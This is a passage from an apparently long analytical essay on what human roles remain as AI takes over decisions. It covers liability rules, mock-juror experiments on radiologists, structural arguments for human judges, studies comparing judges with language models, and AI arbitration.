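Chiodo and colleagues argue that these designs involve a trade-off between explaining a result and attributing responsibility for it. In an involved interaction, each question the machine asks gives some clue to what it is doing, and a record of the person's answers shows what went into the result. But each answer changes what the machine does next, so after 20 questions it may be impossible to tell whose contribution led to a mistake. With trivial monitoring or endpoint action, the person's part is easy to identify, but the machine's work remains a black box.

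They call this trade-off unavoidable, which may be too strong. The department could replay a recorded exchange with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. This would work poorly if the changed answer would have led the official to answer later questions differently, but it could still narrow down the source of a mistake.

Clear attribution also doesn't settle how to divide the blame. In the Uber car, a trivial-monitoring set-up, anyone could see that the driver hadn't braked and that this was a cause of the death, but that didn't determine how much of the blame was hers and how much was the company's. When a design makes one person's part easy to see, it can also make her an easy scapegoat.

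Courts can divide damages even when nobody can tell how much each party contributed to the harm. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure by several employers. No one could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay a share of the damages in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for.

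A court could divide damages between a software company and a benefits department in a similar way, but the victim would lose part of the compensation if one of them were bankrupt. Parliament changed the mesothelioma rule within months for this reason, and victims can now claim the full amount from any one responsible employer.

### What mock jurors punish

Experiments with radiologists give some idea of how ordinary people assign liability when a person and an AI disagree. In a study in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge an invented radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The medical software company AZmed summarises the results:

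| What the AI did | Found the radiologist liable, brain bleed | Found the radiologist liable, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each row. Bernstein warns in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it when no AI was involved.

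When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who found the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent. This is reasonable, because ignoring an alarm is less careless when the alarms are often false. It also means that a radiologist who wrongly overrules a very reliable AI should expect to be judged harshly.

A second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, varied when the radiologist looked at the scan. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent decided that he had failed in his duty of care when he looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 per cent when he looked both before and after seeing it.

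The order of reading therefore seems to affect blame, but the second radiologist also read the scan twice, so participants may have given him credit for the extra effort rather than the order. Both experiments used written summaries, so they can't show what a real jury would decide after days of evidence and argument.

Even so, hospitals have an incentive to adopt the double reading, which may protect the radiologist more than the patient. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who judged first were no better at resisting a failing AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says radiologists hesitate to disagree with the AI because they fear being the only one who was wrong, and patients then bear the worry and cost of unnecessary tests. If radiologists agree with the AI to protect themselves, the hospital learns very little from their agreement.

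### Who pays

Several legal changes would move liability away from the person who works most directly with the AI system. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to show that anyone was careless.

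The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. According to Htin, a court must presume that the AI caused the harm if technical complexity makes the causal link excessively difficult for the victim to explain. The victim must still show that the link is likely, and the developer can present evidence against it.

However, the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It could help a patient injured by a defective diagnostic system, but not a claimant who went eight months without a benefit. It is also aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it wouldn't make a hospital pay merely for giving its radiologists too little time.

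American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots, according to Crootof and colleagues. The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If an AI agent damaged a stranger's computer during a routine job for its user, the stranger could seek compensation from the developer. The act is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

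Htin prefers to keep negligence, which requires fault, because liability without fault could burden developers with risks they can't foresee. Under his proposal, organisations that use AI would have to design the human's job around what people can do. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised safety standard.

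### When the machine rarely errs

A more reliable system makes negligence harder to establish. American courts often use the Learned Hand formula, under which someone is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose a wrong refusal costs a claimant £3,000, and having a person read a file properly costs £2 and catches 60 per cent of errors. If the system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, each reading prevents £18 of harm on average, so a department that skips it is negligent. If the system is wrong in one case in 2,000, each reading prevents only 90p of harm, and the department may reasonably skip it. Five in every 10,000 claimants will then receive a wrong decision although nobody has been negligent. They need compensation and an explanation as much as anyone did under the old system.

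Someone therefore still has to answer for the outcome as the system improves, but the official becomes a worse candidate. Suppose she once caught 600 of 1,000 errors. The system now makes ten, and because they are so rare she catches two. Claimants are much better off, but she must answer for the eight errors she missed, which she had little chance of stopping. She is also in a weak position when she disagrees with the system, because people will ask why she ignored such a reliable machine if she wrongly overrules it, and why she was needed if she follows it and it is wrong.

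The people who chose and configured the system have gained control. They set the thresholds, decide how many files an official must read, and can withdraw the system if it fails. They also see results from thousands of cases, so they are more likely than the official to know where it goes wrong. Each improvement to the system makes the role less fair to the official unless responsibility moves to the people who control it.

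If a whole department shares responsibility, nobody may end up answering for the outcome. The official may also stop caring about her work once someone else answers for it. The department can reduce both risks by naming who is responsible for each choice before anything goes wrong. The official would sign for what she actually read, the head of the claims system for the threshold and the decision to keep using the software, and the manager for the time allowed per file. If the manager later wanted to cut that time from three minutes to 20 seconds, he would have to sign for the change.

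## Which jobs would remain if the machine never erred?

Suppose the benefits department could buy a system that never made a mistake. It would read every neurologist's letter correctly and apply every rule as written. The error-free machine test is to ask what would be lost if such a machine took over a person's role. If nothing would be lost, the person is there only because machines make mistakes; otherwise, the role is at least partly structural.

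The test separates two arguments that are easy to confuse. Someone who says a person must decide benefit claims may mean that the software isn't good enough yet, which better software would fix, or that a person should decide however good the software becomes.

| Job | What it is for | Does that depend on errors? | As errors approach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Finding and correcting errors | Yes | It shrinks to occasional sampling, then has no purpose |
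| Deciding | Settling what the facts leave open | No | The open questions remain, though someone could delegate them |
| Approving | Giving an action its authority | Partly | Nobody needs to stop mistakes, but a person may still refuse a sound proposal |
| Interpreting | Applying an output to a person and giving reasons | Mostly | The machine can do most of it, but can't account for a choice that a person made |
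| Building trust | Making people willing to rely on a decision | Mostly | A good record does much of the work, but some people still want a hearing |
| Bearing responsibility | Having someone who answers for the outcome | No | Blame becomes rare, but someone must still answer for using the machine |

Whether interpreting would remain depends on what "never errs" means. The warehouse worker's score of 7 was correct for the facts the system had, but the system didn't know that he drove a forklift. If an error-free machine only has to calculate scores correctly, the official still has to allow for his job. If it has to reach the right result for him, it must already know about the forklift. The test has to use the second meaning, because the first would count a role as structural even when one more question on the form could replace it.

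The test also assumes that everyone knows the machine is error-free. A real department could only know this by continuing to sample its output, so some checking would remain even if the machine never erred.

### Three grades of role

Roles in the weakest grade exist only because machines err. Checking is the clearest case, but much of what people call approval also belongs in this grade, because approvers mostly refuse proposals that look mistaken. A department can drop these roles once errors are rare and mild enough.

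Roles in the middle grade exist because a law or another rule assigns them to a person. If the department may not send a refusal without an official's authorisation, her approval is necessary even when the system is always right. But whoever made the rule can repeal it. A manager might change an office procedure in an afternoon, but replacing American judges would be much harder. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) points out that the US Constitution provides for judges to take oaths and receive salaries, and concludes that AI judges would require a constitutional amendment. The difficulty of changing the rule makes the human role secure, but it isn't a reason to want a human there.

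In the strongest grade, only a person can perform the act, even if a machine can produce the same words. Suppose the system writes "your payment will arrive on Friday" and is never wrong. The message is a reliable forecast, but it is a promise only if someone has an obligation to pay on Friday and would wrong the claimant by failing to. Similarly, an apology needs someone who accepts having done wrong, and testimony needs a witness who vouches for what she saw and can go to prison for lying.

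This grade covers fewer cases than it seems to, because organisations can act through machines. The department can promise a payment in a letter that no employee has written or read, as long as people run the department and it has to keep the promise.

Bearing responsibility includes acts of this kind, such as apologising for a wrongful refusal. So does one part of interpreting, because only the official can testify to why she made her own choice. Deciding is different, because if a machine chose which patient got the last hospital bed, that patient would still get it. Deciding therefore belongs in the middle grade unless people should make such choices whatever the law says, and defenders of structural roles offer several reasons why they should.

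### Power that someone can take away

One argument concerns who should hold authority:

1. People who have power over others should lose it if they use it badly.
2. The threat of removal restrains them because they have something to lose.
3. A machine has no career, income or reputation to lose.
4. A person should therefore hold the power.

Volokh treats the machine's lack of ambition as an advantage. American federal judges have life tenure partly so that they won't decide cases with their next job in mind. An AI judge wouldn't have this temptation, so he suggests replacing it every three years. A bad AI judge would be much easier to remove than a bad human one. Human evaluators would choose each new version and might serve staggered 18-year terms.

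But in Volokh's scheme, human evaluators still do the removing. They hold the ultimate authority, and voters or politicians choose them. The argument therefore still holds, but it supports putting a person in charge of the machine, and that person need not read individual files. The benefits department would need a minister who could withdraw the system and who could lose her post for failing to do so.

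A related argument is that people should be able to demand a justification from whoever holds power over them, and bring about a change if the justification is poor. For that, they need someone who can hear the demand and act on it. If machines wrote the benefit rules, decided the claims and dealt with the complaints, a claimant would have nobody to persuade.

One objection is that a legislature could authorise the machine. The official is not elected either, and the statute that gives her power could have named a computer system instead. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, adds that states often act without explaining themselves to the people affected. A legislature can change someone's rights without giving them a hearing, and the US Supreme Court can decline an appeal without saying why. Huq argues that machine decisions do have reasons behind them, which people supplied earlier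 when they chose the system's purpose and data.

Authorising the system by law answers the claim that only a person can lawfully exercise power, but someone would still need to revise the arrangement later. Suppose a statute let the system decide claims for two years and required the minister to defend its results in parliament before renewing the arrangement. Claimants could then challenge the system through their representatives. They would lose that chance if the statute also let the system write its own rules and choose its successor.

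Huq considers another advantage of human decisions, that they leave the law's aims partly open. The designers of the systems he discusses had to specify a goal completely, whereas an official can respond to changing ideas of what is reasonable. He replies that another part of the political system could provide this flexibility. Today's language models can also work from a vaguely worded standard. The need for revision is a good reason for people to set and reconsider the rules, but a weaker one for them to decide every claim.

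### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the usual defence of human judgement, that people catch disastrous errors, to "wear thin" as machines improve. They offer one based on democratic equality instead. In outline, it runs:

1. In a democracy, people govern themselves as equals.
2. Those who judge others should therefore be open to the same kind of judgement, so that the two could in a meaningful sense change places.
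3. A juror could one day be a defendant, but a machine could not.
4. A machine should therefore not replace the juror, even if it would reach better verdicts.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call this condition role-reversibility. A juror who could be in the dock herself judges with the thought "there but for the grace of god", and her verdict is an act of self-rule. They add that courts will be ready for robot jurors when they have robot defendants. They consider role-reversibility one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim it is why juries came into existence.

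The benefits official meets the condition because she could develop epilepsy next year and have to claim under the rule she now applies. Changing places is a remote possibility for some decision-makers, such as a wealthy judge who is subject to the same eviction law as everyone else but has little reason to fear it. If role-reversibility requires only that the same law applies to the judge, it may do little to change how she judges. Many human judges would fail the condition too if it required a real chance of changing places.

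Another difficulty is that role-reversibility may only be a means to an end. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that it serves substantive ends that AI judges might achieve without it. It could then be necessary only while humans are the judges. For instance, a judge who may face the law herself has a reason not to make it crueller than she could bear. A machine with no interests of its own might not need this restraint.

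This objection is strong if the goal is fair treatment but weaker if the goal is self-rule, because even when an outside power judges people fairly, they are not judging themselves. The benefits claimant might reasonably care more about a fair result than about self-rule. In a criminal trial, the community condemns one of its members, so it is more plausible that the condemnation should come from people who share his position.

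In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later added that role-reversibility makes mercy possible in practice. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible, even in principle, to automate. A machine could shorten the sentences of dying prisoners in exactly the cases where a merciful judge would. On their view, the prisoners would get shorter sentences but not mercy, which puts mercy in the same grade as promises and apologies.

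Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it, and a right to a human judge can't rest on the hope of receiving it. This is a good objection to an individual right, but a state could still decide that it should be able to show mercy. It could then give one human official the power to pardon and let machines handle the ordinary decisions.

### Being understood

According to the dignity argument, the state owes people a decision-maker who can understand what a decision means to them. That takes more than predicting that a refusal will cause hardship; the decision-maker must be able to fear or suffer such hardship too. If a machine can't, then even its correct refusal deprives the claimant of something he is owed.

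Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also object that automated decisions rely too much on what can be measured, which changes the nature of the decision. An error-free machine would meet part of this objection, since ignoring something important about a claimant would be an error. It would not answer the claim that emotional and moral considerations must be weighed by a being who can feel why they matter.

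Huq doubts that people respect each other as reliably as the argument assumes. In a busy welfare office, a claimant may have to reveal his problems to a powerful stranger who judges him in minutes and may dislike him. Huq thinks an impersonal machine could spare the claimant some of that humiliation. He cites users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. He also suspects that the demand for a human is little more than an aesthetic preference, and that the next generation may find machine decisions ordinary.

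The welfare office example shows that a human decision can be degrading, but it doesn't show that a machine would understand the claimant any better. An official with 20 seconds for each file is able to understand the claimant but doesn't have the time. The dignity argument therefore supports a meeting with someone who has time to listen much more than it supports an official's signature. It also gives the department no reason to force a meeting on a claimant who would rather deal with a machine.

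Volokh thinks only the result matters. He argues that if a program reliably produces moving poetry translations, it doesn't matter that the program can't feel anything. Likewise, if people who don't know who wrote each sentencing decision find the machine's wiser and more compassionate than a human's, they should accept the machine as a judge.

A blind comparison works for translation because the reader wants the poem. But someone who exchanges letters with a friend for years, and then discovers that the friend was a program, may feel a loss even though every letter is unchanged. A blind comparison of decisions likewise works for a claimant who wants only the right payment. If he also wants somebody to recognise what has happened to him, the comparison can't measure what he would lose if a machine made the decision.

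### A right to a better machine

Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and wider social effects. He concludes that none of them supports such a right. His most difficult case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious employee investigated and found the mistake.

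Huq thinks Taylor needed a better system, though most people would conclude that she needed a human. Any process, including a criminal trial, makes some errors, so he asks whether the system was flawed, not whether it was wrong about her. He also warns that adding people can increase errors. After the US Supreme Court let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

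Huq therefore proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet common industry standards. The right would also cover due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* concludes that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a human only to prevent mistakes. It does less to settle the structural arguments. Huq says that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, though he bases this on what the technology could do when he wrote. As the technology improves, that limit moves, and he would need another reason to keep people in charge of ethical choices. Courts or regulators would also have to enforce the right he proposes, so people would still have to judge whether the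 machine was good enough.

Volokh would judge that by having a program compete with, say, ten average professionals on the same ten tasks, while a panel of experts assesses the work without knowing who produced it. The program is good enough if it does at least as well as the average professional. For questions of law, the panelists would say whose opinions persuaded them most often. Volokh chooses persuasion because lawyers disagree about which answers are correct. His AI judge would write the best opinion it could for every possible result, then choose the result with the most persuasive opinion.

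He accepts that the opinion might not describe how the machine reached its result, but says human judges often can't explain their own judgements reliably either. He also doesn't mind that a machine can't be sincere or feel bound by an oath, since he regards oaths as a means to fair results.

In the trial with Claude Code, analysts usually adopted whichever defensible method the agent had been randomly told to favour, which is a reason to worry about persuasion as a standard. Volokh's evaluators would have some protection, because the machine would compare the best argument for each result instead of promoting one result. But they would still choose the judge that most convinced people like themselves, who may all overlook the same thing. Volokh suggests that an all-human council could limit the machine's role by reviewing the most controversial constitutional questions.

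Some people suspect, with some reason, that arguments for structural roles are a cover for protecting jobs. Huq mentions a nurses' union that urged patients to insist on a registered nurse, and a Californian judge who warned that technology could not replace judges' knowledge and experience. Their appeals resemble the case for what Crootof and colleagues call a "warm body" role.

An interested party can still have a good argument, so it helps to ask how many people the argument requires and which ones. The argument about removable power requires a minister, and the argument from mercy may require one person who can pardon. Role-reversibility, if anything, favours jurors from the general public over professional judges. Only the dignity argument might require a large staff, who would spend their time meeting claimants. None of these arguments would justify keeping five hundred officials to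 sign refusals.

### The price of a human decision

Suppose officials would get 5 per cent of 10,000 claims wrong and a machine would get 1 per cent wrong. Keeping the officials would then mean 500 wrong decisions instead of 100, or one extra wrong decision for every 25 claims.

The number of extra wrong decisions that result from keeping the officials rises as the machine improves. It is 490 when the machine's error rate is 0.1 per cent and reaches its maximum of 500 when the machine is error-free, because the officials make only 500 errors in total. A perfect machine is therefore the hardest test for the structural arguments, since anyone who still wants the officials must be willing to accept all 500 errors.

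Communities sometimes choose human decisions even when a machine's are more accurate. Huq describes how in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions, which were far less successful.

The department has options besides a human for every claim and no humans at all. The table compares some of them, using the same error rates.

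| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Compared with the machine alone | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide every claim | 500 | 400 more | Everything the structural arguments ask for, if officials have time |
| People set the rules and can withdraw the machine | 100 | No change | Removable authority and someone to answer for the system |
| The same, with appeals to an official | 80 | 20 fewer | Also a human judge for anyone who appeals |
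| The same rules, but officials decide the 200 gravest claims | 108 | 8 more | Also a human judge in those 200 cases |

Baum and Laux call setting the rules "anticipatory involvement". It adds no errors to individual cases because nobody intervenes in them, but a badly chosen rule can harm everyone it applies to.

The row for appeals assumes that 400 refused claimants appeal, 40 of them with good reason. An official who looks at each case afresh, and is wrong 5 per cent of the time, corrects 38 of the 40 mistakes. But she also wrongly reverses 18 of the 360 correct refusals, so the net reduction is 20 errors.

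The result depends on who appeals. If only 10 of the 400 had good reason, she would correct nine or ten mistakes and add 19 or 20. By the same arithmetic as for checking, these appeals reduce errors only if more than one in 20 is justified. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades their children deserved and win from fallible human reviewers. The department could reduce this problem by helping poorer claimants appeal and looking for patterns in successful appeals, so that one person's complaint improves the system for everyone.

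Most structural purposes therefore don't require the department to accept all the extra errors. Removable authority and answerability need people who control the system. An appeal or an unhurried meeting can provide much of the respect for dignity that claimants are owed. Role-reversibility is the hardest to achieve without extra errors, because it concerns who makes the judgement. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judgement only in certain spheres, and in a small number of grave cases the extra errors may be justified. Eight extra errors still mean that eight people get the wrong result, so the department should have to explain what those 200 claimants gain in return.

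### When there is no right answer to get wrong

These calculations assume that people agree on the right answers, as they do about a seizure count. People don't agree on how many lost working days are too many, so neither the official nor the machine has an error rate on that question, and nobody can calculate what would be lost by keeping her.

The department could produce a figure anyway. It might ask a panel of senior officials to decide 1,000 old claims and count every disagreement with the majority as an error. A machine that always agreed with the panel would count as error-free, but only because the department had chosen that panel. Volokh, who recognises this difficulty, expects designers to build rival AI judges with different approaches to the law, and says the choice between them might remain political.

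Where there is no agreed answer, accuracy is not a reason to replace the official or to keep her. The machine might still be cheaper, quicker and more consistent. The remaining disagreement is about who has the right to choose, and the arguments about removal and answerability matter most here. They support a choice that people make openly and can later reverse, whether the minister makes it for everyone or an official makes it for one claimant.

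The wording of a law affects how much is left to choose. Huq contrasts a speed limit of 50 miles per hour with an instruction to "drive reasonably". The limit makes most explanations a driver might offer irrelevant, while the instruction allows for circumstances nobody listed. But he expects a machine applying such a standard thousands of times to develop detailed rules of its own. If the benefits system began to refuse everyone who lost fewer than five days a month, it would have created a rule that no one had voted for or signed. Someone would have to notice the pattern and decide whether to adopt it.

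Most claims contain both kinds of question. For the warehouse worker, the department could let the machine establish the number of seizures, the days lost and the conditions at the packing line. The official could change those findings only if the worker produced new evidence. She would decide whether it is reasonable to expect a man in his position to work, and would sign that part of the letter.

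## Courts: who may judge and who must sign

When a judge signs an order, other people have to obey it, whether by paying money or going to prison. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it but binds nobody else, and the court can punish her if she had no good grounds for vouching. Both roles involve checking, deciding, approving, interpreting, building trust and bearing responsibility.

| Job | Judge | Lawyer who signs | If the machine never erred |
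|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Tests the evidence and the parties' legal claims | Makes sure that the cases she cites exist and support her | Neither would need to |
| Deciding | Settles what the law and evidence leave open | Chooses, with her client, what to argue | Both remain |
| Approving | Makes the order binding | Authorises the filing | Both remain while the law requires them |
| Interpreting | Applies the law to this case and gives reasons | Explains the law to the client and the client to the court | A machine could do most of it |
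| Building trust | Hears the loser before ruling against him | Lets the court take her word | Weaker, though some people still want a hearing |
| Bearing responsibility | Faces appeals and, rarely, removal | Faces fines, discipline and the loss of her licence | Both remain |

Judges seldom face consequences for their mistakes, because in most countries nobody can sue them over a ruling. Their lasting roles are therefore mainly to decide and to give the decision its authority. A lawyer's signature matters mainly because it lets the court hold someone responsible for what was signed.

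### Where the law requires a human judge

If Volokh is right that AI judges would need a constitutional amendment, the US requirement is the hardest of these to change. Italy's requirement is in an ordinary statute. Article 15 of the bill, as the Italian Senate approved it in March 2025, allows AI to support administrative work but leaves interpretation, the evaluation of evidence and judgment to human judges (European Criminal Bar Association [ECBA], 2025). The bill became law that September.

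The EU's AI Act classifies systems that support judicial decisions as high-risk, and its preamble adds that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance on AI makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their names.

A later Italian parliament could repeal Article 15 as easily as this one passed it. Paar (2026) thinks a country that accepted AI judges would also face a larger task than changing the text, which is rethinking what courts are for in a democracy.

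These rules reserve the decision for a person, but a machine can do much of the work that leads to it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that, of 112 US federal judges surveyed, more than 60 per cent used at least one AI tool in their work and 30 per cent used AI for legal research. ECBA also mentions an experiment in which the Rotterdam District Court used AI to help draft the part of a criminal judgment that explains the sentence. When AI helps draft that explanation, a judge can choose the sentence herself but sign reasons that played no part in her choice.

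### Too big a job for one judge

The AI Act will require courts to appoint overseers for their high-risk systems, and the judges who use a system are the obvious candidates. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examines the professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases judges would bring to the task, and concludes that it is too big for them alone.

Judges are good at testing evidence, and their independence gives them more freedom to reject a system's output than most officials have. But a judge sees one case at a time, so, like the doctors who used the sepsis model, she is poorly placed to notice that a system is failing across thousands of cases. She also has a backlog, and following the system is usually quicker than explaining why she didn't.

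Banks discusses selective adherence, the tendency to follow a system's advice when it fits what one already believes. A judge with this tendency would correct the system mainly when its advice contradicted her prejudices. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, a project description from a Dutch research consortium, adds that judges may use their discretion so differently that litigants lose the consistency the system was meant to provide.

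*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) would give the responsibility to dedicated bodies that handle both the design of these systems and the review of their results. Judges would decide cases, and these bodies would look for patterns of error. Such a body should probably sit within the judiciary, because a ministry that could adjust the system between cases could influence judgments without speaking to a judge.

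### The same case for judges and machines

Judges' real cases rarely have an agreed right answer, so researchers have compared judges with AI models on cases written for experiments. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The defendant had been convicted of aiding atrocities committed by an army he supported, and the judges had to decide whether to uphold the conviction. Some judges read a precedent that supported the conviction, and others read one that undermined it. The description of the defendant also varied. In one version he was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he ridiculed the tribunal.

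When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful man, 91 per cent of law students upheld the conviction, but only 40 per cent of the judges did. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when the project began, upheld it in all 25 runs. Across the experiment, the judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, but none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o did not favour him even when instructed to take sympathy into account.

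The sample was small, and the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. Posner and Saran also concede that remorse might have some bearing on the man's intent.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) therefore used a more ordinary dispute and a newer model, GPT-5. A woman is badly injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her all of it, but Kansas law would cap it at $250,000. The judge has to choose which law applies.

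In some versions of the case, the court sits in Wyoming, where a rule selects the state where the accident happened. In the others, it sits in South Dakota, where a standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. In the original experiment, this was taken to mean the state where both people lived.

GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52 per cent of the time. The table shows how often they followed the law in different versions, giving equal weight to those with a sympathetic plaintiff and those with a sympathetic defendant.

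| What the law required | Wyoming's rule | South Dakota's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Full damages | 88% | 64% |
| Capped damages | 67% | 26% |

The judges complied least when the law would have cut an injured woman's damages by two-thirds and a vague standard gave them room to avoid that. Posner and Saran suggest that judges who departed from the standard may have been trying to do justice, or may have made a mistake, most often about which state the plaintiff lived in. They also doubt that the South Dakota standard allows only one lawful answer. One judge applied Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place in Kansas, and dismissed the couple's shared home state as trivial.

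If South Dakota's standard leaves judges a real choice, Wyoming is the fairer comparison because its rule leaves nothing to decide. The judges followed that rule about 77 per cent of the time, so GPT-5's lead falls from 48 percentage points to 23. That is still a large lead, although the judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

Other models' scores varied widely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, but the older GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it followed South Dakota's standard every time and never followed Wyoming's rule. A Wyoming court that relied on it would have made the same mistake in every case.

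In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied the conflict between following a rule and being fair. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions, they compared three models from 2024 and 2025 with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the two considerations. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Whoever writes the instruction for such a model therefore makes much of the decision before the case arrives.

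In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), AI models and 123 retired judges sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. The study cautiously uses that average as a stand-in for the unknown correct sentence and suggests that the models can be more accurate than judges. But a program that always gave the average would score perfectly by this measure, so the result is good evidence that the models are consistent but much weaker evidence that their sentences are right.

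Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. GPT-5's results now count against their argument when the task is to apply a clear rule to agreed facts. The experiments provide much less support for letting a model settle an open question, or for letting it judge a witness, since every case was presented in writing.

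Posner himself wants to keep human judges. In a lecture summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that models learn from judges' published reasons, which often differ from their real ones. He also said that in a close case he wanted a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it", but this reason applies only when the law doesn't clearly favour either side.

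### When both sides agree to a machine

The view that a judge must be human is harder to defend in arbitration. An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, so the parties could in principle agree to give that power to a machine.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. It handles only two-party disputes that an arbitrator can settle from documents, without a hearing (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties must agree to use it. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards (Mayer Brown, 2025).

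The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a system that summarises each side's claims and evidence. The parties correct the summaries, and the system then analyses the main issues. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis and gives the system feedback. The system drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises if necessary, signs and issues. The association insists that the human always decides.

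The parties can check the summaries well, because each knows its own case and has money at stake. But they don't see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, where an error would do the most damage. Only the arbitrator can catch those errors, and he starts from the system's account of the case. Whether he decides or merely approves depends on how much of the original evidence he reads.

*The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, notes that the tool had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides had to agree to use it. No one could yet say how it worked in practice, but the AAA was already advertising cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and decisions 20 to 25 per cent faster.

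Suppose two building firms went further and agreed to let software decide, with no human reviewer, who should pay for a cracked floor. They could have settled the matter by tossing a coin, so using software seems to wrong no one. Role-reversibility matters less here than in a criminal trial, because the community isn't condemning anyone.

The machine's authority comes from the two firms' agreement, but one firm may still need a court to make the other pay. American courts enforce arbitration awards under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor Amy Schmitz says a court might not enforce an award that no human had signed. Another law professor, David Horton, explains that courts can overturn awards only on narrow grounds, such as bias or misconduct, and generally can't examine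 the reasoning. He doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. People who agree to arbitration therefore give up most of their chance to have a court correct a mistake.

The law on how far arbitrators may rely on AI is still unsettled. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing side accused the arbitrator of having ChatGPT decide the case, but a federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The next month, California's Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI and sent it to the Assembly. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI.

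Consent is also much weaker when one side, unlike the building firms, has little choice. The AAA expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes, where people often accept an arbitration clause because they need the job or the phone contract. Consent can justify replacing a human judge when both sides could easily have refused and only their own money is at stake. But if one side says it never really agreed, a court has to decide whether it did, because the machine's authority depends on that agreement.

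### What a lawyer's signature promises

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing. After a reasonable inquiry, she certifies by filing it that its legal arguments have a proper basis and that its factual claims are supported by evidence or likely to be. She also certifies that the filing has no improper purpose, such as harassing the other side. People who represent themselves certify the same things.

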